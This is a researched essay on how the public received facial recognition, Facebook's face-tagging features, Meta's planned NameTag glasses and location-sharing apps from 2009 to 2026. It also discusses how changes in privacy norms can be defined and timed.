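# Public attitudes to facial recognition, photo tagging and location sharing, and how long privacy norms take to change

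## Face recognition, tagging, location sharing and what a privacy norm is

Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces to identify people. Photo tagging means attaching a person's name or account to their image in a photo, and location sharing means letting other people or a company see where one's phone is. Research on facial recognition goes back to the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe's group at Panoramic Research located facial landmarks by hand and used a computer to compare them. The public mostly encountered all three practices much later, on social networks and smartphones. In December 2010 Facebook combined facial recognition with tagging when it announced Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognised faces in uploaded photos and suggested names for them.

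According to a common account, a few specialists then raised the alarm, and the wider public came to agree with them over some years. Whether that happened, and how long it took, depends on exactly what people objected to and what counts as a changed norm.

### From a photograph to a name

According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a detector first finds the face in an image, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, typically 112 to 256 pixels a side, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers, the faceprint. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs labelled by person, until it gives similar lists for the same face and dissimilar lists for different people, whatever the pose, lighting or age. The National Academies would drop the word "faceprint" in favour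 of "template", because a fingerprint is an image and this is a set of numbers derived from one. An attacker can still use the numbers to rebuild a rough likeness of the face, with some difficulty, and can infer the person's sex from them.

In the last step a comparator takes two faceprints and returns a similarity score. One common method treats each faceprint as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the angle between the two arrows, for instance by its cosine:

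similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Developers use their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and at least one from 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the faces match. The system's operator may set a threshold above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces how often strangers are matched as the same person, but it also causes the system to miss more true matches.

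Verification makes this comparison once, checking one face against one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches one face against many stored faces and ranks the results, so it has more chances to make a false match. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A phone will then almost never open for the wrong person, but a search of one face against 12 million strangers should produce about 12 wrong names.

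Real errors are less evenly spread than that, because relatives look alike. The National Academies describe a test in which the database held a photograph of one woman among 12 million unrelated people. When given a picture of her sister, every algorithm ranked the woman as the closest match. Operators can suppress many false matches with a strict similarity threshold, but police investigators usually work without one. Their searches always return a list of the most similar candidates, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human reviewer has to choose.

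Face recognition searches are very reliable when the photographs are good. The leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. Accuracy drops sharply when the subject isn't cooperating with the photographer.

### Why verification and identification draw different objections

Someone who unlocks a phone with their face has normally chosen to, knows it is happening and gets convenience in return. The objections are mostly about error and theft. The phone may lock out its owner or work less well for people with darker skin. The faceprint may also leak. Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog's *When Selfies Become Surveillance Beacons* (2016), an essay for the Schirn art gallery, compares a leaked faceprint to a compromised password. Unlike a password, though, a face is not easy to replace. Better engineering can address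 a fair part of these complaints.

Facial recognition can identify people without their cooperation, at a distance and from footage recorded years earlier, and they have little chance of detecting it. The National Academies compare it with phone tracking and licence plate readers, which a determined person can avoid with some effort, whereas hiding one's face from every camera is close to impossible. A search that never made a mistake would satisfy critics worried about wrongful arrest but would be the worst case for those worried about losing anonymity in public. As the software improves, concern could therefore fall among the first group and rise among the second.

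These terms are not used consistently. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that no definition is generally accepted, and that some include software that only detects a face or estimates an age. At US airports, the Traveler Verification Service searches a gallery of many faces, despite its name, while the Transportation Security Administration calls its one-to-one checks "facial comparison". A survey respondent who hears "facial recognition at airports" could reasonably think of either kind of check.

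### Tags, check-ins and other people's choices

To tag someone manually on Facebook, a user marked a square around the person's face and typed a name. The name then appeared when a viewer's cursor passed over the face, with a link to the person's profile if there was one. With Tag Suggestions, users no longer had to type the name. According to Welinder's *A Face Tells More Than a Thousand Posts* (2012), the software measured a person's face in photos that friends had already tagged, looked for that face in new uploads and suggested the name to the uploader. It did this for everyone who had not opted out. Welinder also concluded from Facebook's data policy that the company did not distinguish between widely shared photos and those a user had restricted to, say, her family. A photo meant for relatives could therefore help a much larger circle of contacts identify her elsewhere.

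A location check-in is a single announcement, to chosen contacts or to everybody, that a user is at a named place. Continuous location sharing repeatedly sends the phone's position to a partner, a group of friends or a company until somebody switches it off. A user decides on each check-in separately, but she decides only once to turn on continuous sharing, which then reveals her visits to a clinic or a job interview as well as to a concert.

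All of these tools can expose people who never used them. Welinder recounts an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers photographed students on campus and compared the pictures with Facebook photos that anyone could view without logging in. They identified nearly one participant in three within seconds, using face recognition software that was then publicly available. One of these students had no profile picture, but the researchers could identify him because his friends had tagged him in their own public photos.

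Other people can reveal someone's location in a similar way. A photo uploaded from a phone can carry the exact latitude and longitude at which it was taken, so tagging someone in it can show where she was, even if her own phone was at home. A friend's location feed also reveals the location of anyone the viewer knows is travelling with that friend. Privacy settings mostly control what a user's own account shares, so the number of people who turn a feature off is a poor measure of how many people it exposes.

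### Four parts of a norm

A privacy norm is a shared rule about who may collect or pass on which information, backed by disapproval of those who break it. Four things about such a norm can change, and they need not change together, so a change in the norm may not have a single date.

Suppose a friend tags a user called Anna without asking. Her personal attitude is whether she minds. Her belief about what others do is whether she thinks most people tag without asking, and her belief about what others approve of is whether she thinks most people would find it rude. The legal rule is whether a statute or a court forbids it.

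Law can change well before opinion does. Illinois began to regulate the collection of biometric information in 2008, two years before Tag Suggestions, when few residents can have had a view about software naming them in photographs. Beliefs about what others do can also change quickly, because behaviour on a social network is so visible. Once Anna sees many tagged pictures, she will conclude that everyone tags, whatever she feels about it herself. If she also infers that everyone approves, she will probably keep quiet, and her silence will give her friends the same impression. A group can follow a rule for years that most of its members privately dislike, then abandon it abruptly once a few people complain. Threshold models represent this pattern by assuming that each person objects only after a certain share of others has.

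The word "expectation" is also ambiguous. It may mean what a person believes will happen to information about her or what she believes ought to happen. Someone can expect a shop to scan her face and still believe that it should not.

Selinger and Hartzog argue that older, relaxed norms about faces also formed when most strangers were hard to identify, a condition nobody had needed to state. People show their faces in the street and call each other by name within earshot of strangers, which makes names and faces seem like the least private facts there are. But human memory is limited, and people usually couldn't find out who a stranger on a train was. On this reading, someone who doesn't mind being seen has not thereby agreed to be looked up.

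### One party photograph

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offered a way to describe what has changed in such cases. Her theory is about whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from, rather than whether it is public or private. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a fuller statement, in which a privacy norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which she calls the transmission principle. Such conditions include consent, confidentiality and a judge's warrant. Her example is a video camera in a public place. People can see the passers-by who look at them but not whoever is watching through the camera, so the two differ even though, as the camera's defenders argue, any passer-by could see the same people.

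The same exercise works for a photograph that a guest takes at a party.

| | Shown to friends | Tagged on a social network | Searchable by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The guest who took it | The same guest, through a company | Whoever runs the search service |
| Recipient | A few friends in the room | Everyone the privacy settings admit, and the company | Anyone who has a picture of a face to search with |
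| Subject | The people in the picture | Each named guest | Anyone in the picture whom the search can match |
| Type of information | What the party looked like | Who was there, and perhaps where it was | A faceprint, a name and whatever the name leads to |
| Condition of transfer | Friends look and use discretion | The tagger decides; the guest can remove the tag later | None that the guest set or may even know of |

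Because the picture is the same in all three columns, the argument that "it was already public" sounds persuasive but settles little. Welinder compared posting a photo to showing friends a travel album over coffee. In that analogy, extracting a faceprint is like a friend secretly copying the album and giving it to a third party, who uses it to recognise the owner elsewhere. She found that Tag Suggestions changed the type of information, the recipients and the condition of transfer, and that quicker tagging was too small a benefit to justify this. She still opposed a ban because she thought it would stifle useful technology.

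In Nissenbaum's scheme, a departure from the old norm is only presumptively a violation. The analyst must still weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, and may find the new flow acceptable. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth item, how the information is used, and she has come close to accepting it. Tagging is a good argument for adding it, because a friend types a name so that others can enjoy the picture, and the company that already holds the picture then uses the name to train a face recogniser.

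Judgments of suggested tags depend heavily on which older practice they are compared with. They look like a betrayal beside the photo album, but fairly ordinary beside a school yearbook, which has a name under every face. Diamantis (2025) argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that a company and its users will describe the same setting differently and that the theory provides no way to decide who is right. He adds that firms can change a practice so gradually that nobody protests, and that the altered practice then becomes the benchmark for judging the next change. He is criticizing the theory's use in court, but his warning applies equally to measurement. A researcher who compares each year's habits with the previous year's may find very little change in any given year and miss a large change over fifteen years.

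### Where alarm can end, and how to time it

Alarm about a practice may end in acceptance, with most people saying it is fine, or in rejection, with most people calling it wrong and those who do it losing customers or facing lawsuits or scandal. People may also arrive at a norm that depends on the use, for example approving of a phone that recognises its owner but condemning a stranger who uses a camera to identify people in a café. A single survey question about "facial recognition" would combine those two judgements and make a public with clear views look divided. Nissenbaum cites experiments that varied all five items in short written scenarios. Each item affected respondents' answers, and people filled in missing details in different ways.

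Acceptance is the hardest of these outcomes to establish because resignation and habituation resemble it. People who are resigned to a practice still dislike it but put up with it because resistance seems futile. People who are habituated to it feel less discomfort after repeated exposure, perhaps without ever having decided that the practice is right. Usage figures look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to ask people more than once what they think ought to happen.

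Measuring how long a norm takes to change also requires a starting date, and the possible dates are decades apart. About sixty years have passed since Bledsoe's work, and sixteen since the announcement of Tag Suggestions. The later kind of date makes more sense for public norms, since people cannot form a shared rule about something they have not encountered, though most people hear of a product only after its launch. Ideally, a survey would have recorded opinion before most people had heard of the product. Where the first survey came years later, there is no record of early opinion, and later data cannot supply it.

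The natural end point is a settled norm, which most people state in the same way and which stays stable for years, whether it permits or forbids the practice. Researchers can date the end only in retrospect, because stability takes time to observe. If opinion is still moving at the latest survey, the elapsed time is a minimum. The start and end points must also concern the same part of the norm. The time between a product launch and a statute, for example, measures how fast legislators acted, and attitudes may have settled earlier or not at all.

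A repeated cross-sectional survey, in which a new sample answers the same question each time, can show that public attitudes have shifted, but not whether individuals changed their minds or younger people replaced older ones. A panel study can distinguish between these explanations because it follows the same people over time.

The technology people are judging has also changed. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, face recognition failed to identify the perpetrators even though government databases held their photographs. The National Academies report that when testers later repeated the search with one of the released images and a database of 12 million people, ten current algorithms ranked the right man first. Someone who was untroubled by facial recognition in 2013 but opposed it ten years later may have kept the same norm and been judging a much more capable technology.

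## How Facebook's face tagging was received, 2005 to 2026

Facebook's face features are a good place to look for that pattern, because the company changed the technology several times over two decades while some of its critics stayed the same. In 2011 Edward Markey, then a congressman, objected to Tag Suggestions and wanted Facebook to ask its users before switching the feature on. As a senator in 2026, he objected to a plan to put facial recognition into glasses sold by Meta, Facebook's parent company, and questioned how the company could ask every passer-by for permission.

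How a company can respond to complaints about a feature depends on which part people objected to. It can answer complaints that people weren't told with an announcement, and complaints about a default by changing the setting. If people object to the recognition itself, only dropping the feature will satisfy them.

### Tagging by hand

Robert Sherman, who managed privacy and public policy for Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company built its photo-sharing feature in 2005 after staff noticed that users kept changing their profile pictures to show friends their latest snapshots (Sherman, 2012, *Testimony of Robert Sherman*). He called tagging the modern version of writing captions on the backs of photographs. By December 2010, users were adding about 100 million tags a day.

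Few people outside a household read the names written on the back of a printed photo, but a Facebook tag could show the photo to more people, depending on the settings. Facebook's protections mostly took effect after someone had been tagged. Facebook notified the person, who could then remove the tag or ask for the photo to be taken down.

There is little sign of organised protest against manual tagging. *In re Facebook and the Facial Identification of Users*, a case page by the Washington advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes Facebook's earlier privacy disputes. Hundreds of thousands of users objected in 2006, when the new News Feed disclosed details such as their relationship status. Users sued over Beacon, a 2007 programme that disclosed their purchases and video rentals. In 2009 Facebook reversed new terms of service after users objected to the rights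 it had claimed over their information. EPIC does not single out manual tagging in this history. That is weak evidence that people accepted it, but the News Feed protest shows that Facebook's users could object in large numbers when they noticed something they disliked.

### The same feature, six months apart

Facebook announced Tag Suggestions on 15 December 2010. If someone uploaded photos of a cousin's wedding, the software would group those showing the bride and suggest her name for all of them at once. The company was testing the feature with a small group and planned to extend it over the following weeks.

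Some users objected immediately. Mangalindan (2010) responded to them in *Facebook knows your face. Big deal!*, published in Fortune a day after the announcement. He quoted a reader of another site who thought the feature "just too dangerous" and wanted Facebook to scrap it. Mangalindan admitted that it sounded "somewhat fishy" to have algorithms, rather than a person, bring up his name. But he didn't see how this was more intrusive than Facebook's existing cataloguing of political affiliations and sexual preferences. Only friends could tag a person, and Facebook had promised a way to opt out.

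The large outcry came in June 2011. On 7 June a Facebook engineer, Justin Mitchell, wrote that Tag Suggestions was now available in most countries. The same day Graham Cluley, a consultant at the security firm Sophos, wrote that users were finding the option already enabled and that nobody had told them. Within days, reporters, a congressman and European officials took up the matter.

By then, the feature had been available to Americans for up to six months. The wider roll-out and Cluley's post made it news, so the date of the outcry is not reliable evidence of when people began to feel uneasy.

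In AFP's *Facebook under fire for photo tagging feature* (2011), Cluley complained mainly about notice and consent. Facebook had enabled the feature without telling people, and it didn't let them approve tags before they appeared. He also wrote that many people disliked the idea of Facebook "learning what they look like" without their permission. This comes closest to an objection to the recognition itself, but he was still asking for permission rather than a ban. Markey objected to the default, saying that a useful feature should be able to stand on its own without an automatic sign-up.

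European officials took a similar position. Gerard Lommel, a Luxembourg member of the working party of EU data protection authorities, said that tagging required people's prior consent and that Facebook could not activate it by default. *Facebook Facial Recognition Goes Where Google Doesn’t Dare* (Boulton, 2011) reported his remarks and a European investigation.

A Facebook spokesman conceded that the company "should have been more clear with people during the roll-out process". Critics had wanted Facebook to ask for consent, but it kept the feature on by default and told anyone who disliked it to turn it off in the privacy settings.

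### What EPIC wanted from the regulator

On 10 June 2011 EPIC, the Center for Digital Democracy, Consumer Watchdog and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They accused Facebook of unfair and deceptive practices because it had computed faceprints from users' photos without telling them or getting their consent.

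In the complaint, EPIC also said that when a user turned the feature off, Facebook stopped suggesting the user's name but kept collecting the data. To have an existing faceprint deleted, the user had to contact the company through a link that was hard to find. Even then, Facebook did not say whether it would start collecting data again the next time a friend tagged the user by hand.

The groups also worried about who else might use the data. They cited China's surveillance network, a US programme to secretly photograph travellers, and Iranian agents who posted pictures of activists online and asked the public to identify them. They argued that Facebook had not shown that governments and app developers could not access its faceprints.

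In remarks quoted in The Week's *Facebook's facial recognition*, EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, complained that users thought they were simply tagging their friends when Facebook was building a database to automate identification.

The remedies the groups requested were milder than their warnings. They wanted the FTC to make Facebook stop collecting biometric data unless a user had opted in, secure the data it held and limit disclosure to third parties, but they did not ask for a ban on face recognition on social networks. In 2019, EPIC was still accusing the FTC of failing to act on Facebook's facial recognition.

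### The case for the feature

Facebook first defended face tagging by saying that hardly anyone had complained. According to The Week, a spokesman took this to mean that people were enjoying the feature and finding it useful. The company also said it had built the tool because users found it tedious to tag every friend in every photo.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, put a price on that tedium in ITIF's *No Longer A Nameless Face In the Crowd* (2011). It assumed that a tag took ten seconds by hand and two with a suggestion, that Americans added 30 percent of the 100 million daily tags, and that an hour was worth $30:

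100 million × 0.3 × 8 seconds ≈ 66,700 hours a day

66,700 hours × $30 ≈ $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year

These are rough estimates, as ITIF acknowledged. They value time spent on holiday photos as if it were paid work, and they assume that suggestions speed up every tag. They also count only the tagger's time, leaving out anything people would have paid to stay unnamed.

ITIF's more serious argument was that no user had come forward to demonstrate harm, and that the law should punish abuses such as harassment and defamation rather than tell companies how to use data. EPIC and Cluley thought that taking a faceprint without permission was wrong whatever happened to it afterwards, so more evidence about harm would not have settled the disagreement.

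Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, welcomed the feature for a different reason. He thought face recognition was here to stay, and that governments, repressive regimes and data-mining firms would use it even if the public shunned it. Society would do better, he argued, to make it commonplace, find out what went wrong and regulate that. Wendy Seltzer, a law professor, quoted him with approval in CircleID's *Deceptive Assurances of Privacy?*. She argued that Facebook had made visible a capability that other organisations probably already had, and that if people found it creepy, legislators could use that reaction when they wrote rules for everyone.

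O'Reilly and Seltzer expected the norm to form after people had encountered the technology. That is plausible, but it depends on people noticing what they have encountered, and users could see the suggested name but not the faceprint. Seltzer herself warned that hiding the feature in the interface while leaving it running in the background would be deceptive. EPIC was making much the same accusation about the off switch.

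### Picasa, iPhoto and Google's restraint

Facebook's defenders often pointed out that other companies had offered face recognition first. Mangalindan named Apple's iPhoto '09 and Microsoft's Windows Live Photo Gallery, and ITIF named Picasa, Flickr and iPhoto. Neither mentioned any protest against these earlier products. Nobody seems to have measured how much there was, so any explanation for why the reaction to Facebook differed is partly guesswork.

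The most likely reason is that Facebook connected each labelled face to an account, alongside that person's friends, interests and messages, and kept the resulting faceprint. Someone who labelled faces in iPhoto was organising a collection on her own computer. Facebook also worked at a much larger scale, with more than 500 million active users in 2011 who uploaded over 3 billion photos a month. After News Feed, Beacon and the 2009 terms of service, critics were also ready to see another default setting as part of a pattern.

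Google owned Picasa, yet in 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company was holding face recognition back over privacy concerns. People could use it "in a very, very bad way as well as in a good way", he said. Boulton explains that Google had withheld face recognition from Google Goggles, an app that searched for information about whatever a phone's camera was pointed at. Boulton put the caution down to the trouble Google had in 2010 over its Buzz social network and its Street View cars.

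So Google was willing to help people sort their own albums but not look up a person in front of them. Fear of a backlash is a commercial motive, and one executive's remarks don't establish what the public thought. Still, as early as 2011, before it had released any product that identified strangers, Google expected that doing so would cause trouble.

### The Senate hearing of July 2012

Senator Al Franken raised the same possibility at a hearing on 18 July 2012. He said that once somebody has your faceprint, they can find your name and social network account, and track you in the street and in shops. A better consent screen for Facebook users would not have removed his worry about identification.

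Sherman replied that Facebook's software could not do this because it compared a new photo only with the faceprints of the people the uploader communicated with most, and was not designed to search for strangers. He said that the company encrypted the faceprints, that they were useless without its software, and that the police could not use the system to identify an unknown person. He compared the tag suggestions to the recommendations that Amazon and Netflix make from data their customers have already supplied.

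This was a good answer about the product as it was in 2012, but it described engineering choices that the company could later change.

Facebook had also changed some of the controls that critics complained about. Cluley had said that users could not approve tags in advance, but by the time of the hearing they could review tagged posts before these appeared on their own timelines. EPIC had said that turning off suggestions did not stop data collection, but Sherman testified that it deleted the faceprint. Critics were not satisfied, and one quoted in Norval and Prasopoulou's *Public faces?* argued that opting out was still complicated and that Facebook used persuasive language to talk people out of it.

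Tag Suggestions was not running at the time of the hearing. Sherman said Facebook had taken it down a few months earlier to make it efficient enough for a site that received as many as 300 million new photos a day. Facebook had recently bought Face.com, which had licensed it the technology, and planned to restore the feature soon. Sherman's account gives no evidence that Facebook suspended the feature because of pressure.

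### Did older uses of face recognition shape the debate?

Aletta Norval and Elpida Prasopoulou wanted to know why users had put up with Tag Suggestions more readily than with Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display. They collected government reports, parliamentary papers and industry brochures on biometrics from the United States, Britain and the EU, and sorted the passages by theme. They then compared these themes with those in press coverage, academic work and campaigners' reports.

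The official documents presented machine recognition as only slightly different from the way everyone recognises faces. A 2006 report for Frontex, the EU's border agency, described ordinary recognition as a biometric method that people perform "manually", by comparing a person with an image in the brain. This description made a computer search of a large database seem like the same activity done faster. The report also argued that passport photographs reveal only what people routinely show in public, and that society already accepts them.

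Norval and Prasopoulou conclude that these ideas spread with the technology from border control and policing to social networks, where no settled rules existed. Users who saw Tag Suggestions as an automated version of what friends had always done would find little to object to. Norval and Prasopoulou also think the friendly setting may have falsely reassured users that it could not lead to harmful uses. But border agencies and police forces commonly apply biometrics without asking for explicit consent, and campaigners objected when Facebook did the same.

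The resulting argument was largely about whether Facebook had obtained consent, and people rarely asked whether biometrics was a proportionate way to name one's friends in photographs. The public statements of June 2011 fit this pattern. Welinder asked about proportionality in 2012, though, and both EPIC and Franken looked beyond Facebook to governments and strangers, so anyone who followed the subject closely could have come across the wider questions.

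The explanation for users' calm is harder to accept. Norval and Prasopoulou studied documents and did not interview users, and they call their account only "plausible". Facebook may not have needed the border agencies' arguments, since Sherman's comparisons were with photo captions and online shopping. Glass might also have annoyed people more for the simpler reason that bystanders could see a camera pointed at them, whereas Tag Suggestions worked out of sight on photos that friends had already posted.

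The paper ends with the hopeful suggestion that if social network users come to demand control over their biometric data, the same expectation could spread back to the security agencies.

### New controls, then a shutdown

In December 2017 Facebook extended face recognition beyond tag suggestions. It could now tell people about photos they appeared in but weren't tagged in, warn them if someone else used their face as a profile picture, and read out the names of people in photos to users with impaired vision. The company announced the changes in users' News Feeds and provided a single switch for all the features.

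Sherman, in *Hard Questions*, wrote that people had asked for clearer explanations and a way to turn the technology off completely. He said that Facebook had decided in 2010 to notify people, but did not mention that the company had apologised for its notice in June 2011. Facebook's own research had found that people commonly feared the software would identify them to strangers. Sherman wrote that Facebook had "no plans" for such a feature.

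Facebook had now partly addressed the complaints about notice and control. It reported that its users had a different fear, which resembled what Franken had described five years earlier. Sherman reminded readers that a newspaper had called the Kodak camera a "new terror for the picnic" in 1888, and that norms had later adapted. He added that it was too early to know whether norms would adapt to face recognition too.

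On 2 November 2021 the company announced that it would stop using facial recognition across its platforms. It said it had weighed the helpful uses against "growing concerns" about facial recognition in general. By this account, Facebook's own feature was useful and the problem was the technology's wider reputation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the company stopped only after facing legal and financial consequences, including a lawsuit in Illinois.

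Both explanations may be partly right, and neither requires users to have changed their minds in 2021. The company also remained interested in the technology. That year it tried to put face recognition into the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses but gave up because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026).

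### NameTag

In 2024, two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to a commercial face search service and identified strangers on the Boston subway in real time. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning its own feature, known internally as Name Tag, that would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant.

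The report included a passage from an internal memo, which SAN's *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses* dates to May 2025. According to the memo, the company would launch the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. It planned to introduce the feature at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone else. The memo is evidence that people inside Meta expected organised groups to object and thought good timing could avoid the objection.

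EPIC asked the FTC and state enforcers to investigate on the day the story broke. In March Markey and two other senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wrote to Meta to ask whether the glasses would match faces against Facebook and Instagram profiles, how long it would keep the data and how it would obtain consent from bystanders (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The senators accepted that facial recognition might benefit blind users. At the end of March EPIC and 63 other organisations signed a letter organised by the Consumer Federation of America (EPIC, 2026).

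A second letter followed on 13 April, from 75 organisations led by the American Civil Liberties Union. In the *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), they told Meta to abandon facial recognition in all its wearable devices. They wrote that opt-outs and design changes could not solve the problem because wearers could identify people without their knowledge. They were concerned about stalkers, abusive partners, immigration agents and protesters outside clinics. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica had reportedly sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025.

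The signatories also called the technology unreliable and cited false arrests of Black people, although greater accuracy would only make their main worry worse.

In 2011 campaigners asked Facebook to obtain consent, and by 2026 they regarded consent as unobtainable. Their views on identifying strangers may have changed very little in that time, while the product moved closer to doing it. Tag Suggestions named a user's friends in photos she had uploaded, whereas the campaigners expected NameTag to name strangers in the street. Many of the people who discussed the earlier feature had already seen identifying strangers as the difficult case. Schmidt worried about misuse in 2011, and even ITIF asked that year whether a social network might release an app for discreetly photographing someone to find out their name. ITIF did not think this would necessarily be bad, but it called the question legitimate.

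### The code that appeared and disappeared

In early June 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that software for the feature was already on people's phones. It had found face recognition code called NameTag in the Meta AI app, which wearers use with their glasses. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reports that some core components had been there since January, although the feature did not appear to be enabled. The code could turn a face seen through the glasses into a faceprint, and it stored unrecognised faces on the phone.

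The Electronic Frontier Foundation confirmed the findings by analysing the code without running it. Meta's 5 June update to the app removed nearly all of the face recognition system, including the code for alerts telling a wearer "Person recognized". The foundation claimed a win in *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) but warned that Meta might try again.

Meta's public statements are hard to reconcile. It had said it was only exploring the technology and had made no final decision. After WIRED's report, it said the feature "does not exist" and denied that the report had prompted it to remove the code a day later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The first two statements could both be true in a sense, because inactive code is not a released product. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it would bring NameTag back.

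A month later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the company was exploring several uses for face recognition in the glasses, including help for people with impaired vision. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, took this as confirmation of the plan. Meta was evidently still interested after the code was removed in June.

In July Meta introduced measures against tampering with the glasses to record people covertly. Kimery (2026), in *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*, contrasted this with a separate problem, reports of continuous sensing and face recognition. In August a newly published Meta patent described a system that would recognise the guests at a dinner party and assemble a highlight reel of the evening, as Cox (2026) reported in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition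 to Identify People*. Companies patent many things they never sell, however. In September Meta announced glasses without a camera, which Holloway (2026), in *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds*, describes as a privacy-focused line. Meta will sell them alongside the Ray-Bans with cameras, so buyers can choose whether their glasses have a camera, but the people around them have no say.

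### Who gets into the record

Almost everyone quoted in this history was a campaigner, politician, regulator, executive or journalist with a professional reason to speak. Ordinary users' views are mostly described by other people. Cluley wrote that "many people" were uncomfortable with Tag Suggestions, and Sherman testified that millions had enthusiastically embraced it, but neither gave a figure that anyone could check.

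Facebook's report of few complaints is especially hard to interpret. People can only complain about a feature they have noticed, and the company admitted that it had not explained this one clearly. Users who noticed it but didn't complain might have liked it, or disliked it and thought complaining was pointless. The millions Sherman cited are also hard to interpret, because it is the uploader who accepts a tag suggestion. Facebook can't tell from the uploader's click whether the friend in the picture wanted to be tagged, let alone whether a guest who had never joined Facebook minded being in the picture.

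Official complaints are no better a measure of opinion. EPIC learned through freedom of information requests in 2019 that the FTC had more than 29,000 pending complaints about Facebook. That is roughly one for every 5,000 of the 150 million Americans who used the site in 2011, and the complaints covered every kind of grievance. The low rate does not show that the other users were content. Far more people objected to News Feed in 2006, a change that anyone who logged in could see.

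The growth from four complaining organisations in 2011 to 75 in 2026 is more informative, though only about organisations. Privacy and consumer groups filed the first complaint. Teachers' unions, domestic violence coalitions and reproductive health groups signed the later letter, so concern had clearly spread beyond privacy specialists. But a well-organised campaign can collect signatures quickly, eleven of the 75 were the ACLU and its regional affiliates, and the organisations' members may never have discussed the glasses.

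News sites sometimes try to fill the gap by polling their readers. In a poll accompanying Horne's report on the NameTag code, 68 percent chose "Oh hell no!", but only 69 people voted, all of whom had opened an article about face recognition on a technology site.

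## How location sharing was received, from check-ins to licence plate cameras

Unlike face tagging, location sharing has survey figures from when the practice was new. Foursquare, an app for telling friends which bar or shop one was in, launched in March 2009. By May 2010 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, was asking Americans whether they used such services, though use is only loose evidence of what people thought was right.

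Since then, people have broadly accepted sharing their location with those they choose, and objected when strangers, companies or the police track them. Several episodes don't fit this pattern.

### Check-ins, 2010 to 2013

In November 2010 Foursquare claimed more than four million users worldwide, according to *Few Americans using location-based services* (2010). In the United States, however, Pew Research Center's *4% of online Americans use location-based services* reported that only 1 percent of online Americans used any such service on a given day.

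| Date | Group | Share using a check-in or friend-finding service |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Adult internet users | 5% |
| November 2010 (publication) | Adult internet users | 4% |
| May 2011 | Smartphone owners | 12% |
| Early 2012 | Smartphone owners | 18% |
| May 2013 | Smartphone owners | 12% |

The apparent jump in 2011 is mostly due to Pew reporting on a smaller group, smartphone owners. Twelve percent of them checked in, but they made up only 5 percent of all mobile phone owners (Pew Research Center, 2011). The later fall is also uncertain, because MarketingCharts' *Hispanics Ahead in Use of Check-In Services* (2013) notes that Pew had changed the question slightly. In every survey, however, only a minority checked in, even among people who owned a suitable phone.

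Meanwhile, people were revealing their location in other ways. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 30 percent of adult social media users had at least one account set to add their location to posts, compared with 14 percent who said in 2011 that they had ever done this. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2013), the share of smartphone owners who used their location for directions and similar purposes rose from 55 percent in May 2011 to 74 percent in February 2012, then held steady.

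So people may have tired of announcing their location without minding that others knew it. But some of the 30 percent had probably forgotten the setting was on, so the figure is poor evidence of approval. Teenagers do not seem to have been more relaxed than adults. Pew Research Center cited an earlier survey in which 16 percent of teenage social media users had set their accounts to add their location automatically.

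Friends and families later began sharing their locations continuously through apps such as Apple's Find My and Life360. Pew's questions about check-ins did not cover this, and outsiders can't see it. The main evidence that people accept it is the lack of much organised protest, but this evidence is weak because some people may share their location only to avoid a quarrel with a partner.

### Maps with a larger audience than users expected

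Voluntary location sharing caused alarm, usually when users realised that more people could see their location than they had expected. In February 2010 three Dutch developers launched Please Rob Me, a site that collected check-ins people had posted publicly on Twitter and presented them as a list of empty homes. The check-ins were meant for friends, but burglars could read them too. The developers said they wanted people to think about what they were publishing.

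Google Latitude, launched in 2009, avoided that problem by showing users' positions only to contacts they had approved. Facebook Places, launched in August 2010, raised a different one because users could check in their friends as well as themselves. The ACLU objected that Facebook made it easy to agree to this and hard to refuse. Facebook answered, as it had with photo tags, that the friend could remove the check-in afterwards.

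The same worry returned in 2017 with Snap Map, which placed Snapchat users on a map when they opened the app. Police forces and child-safety groups warned that children could reveal their homes and schools to online contacts they barely knew. Snap replied that users had to opt in and could hide at any time. When Instagram introduced a map in August 2025, users warned each other that it was sharing their locations by default. Within days Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied that the map showed people's live locations only if they had turned sharing on. The warnings were easy to believe because the map also showed posts that users had tagged with a place.

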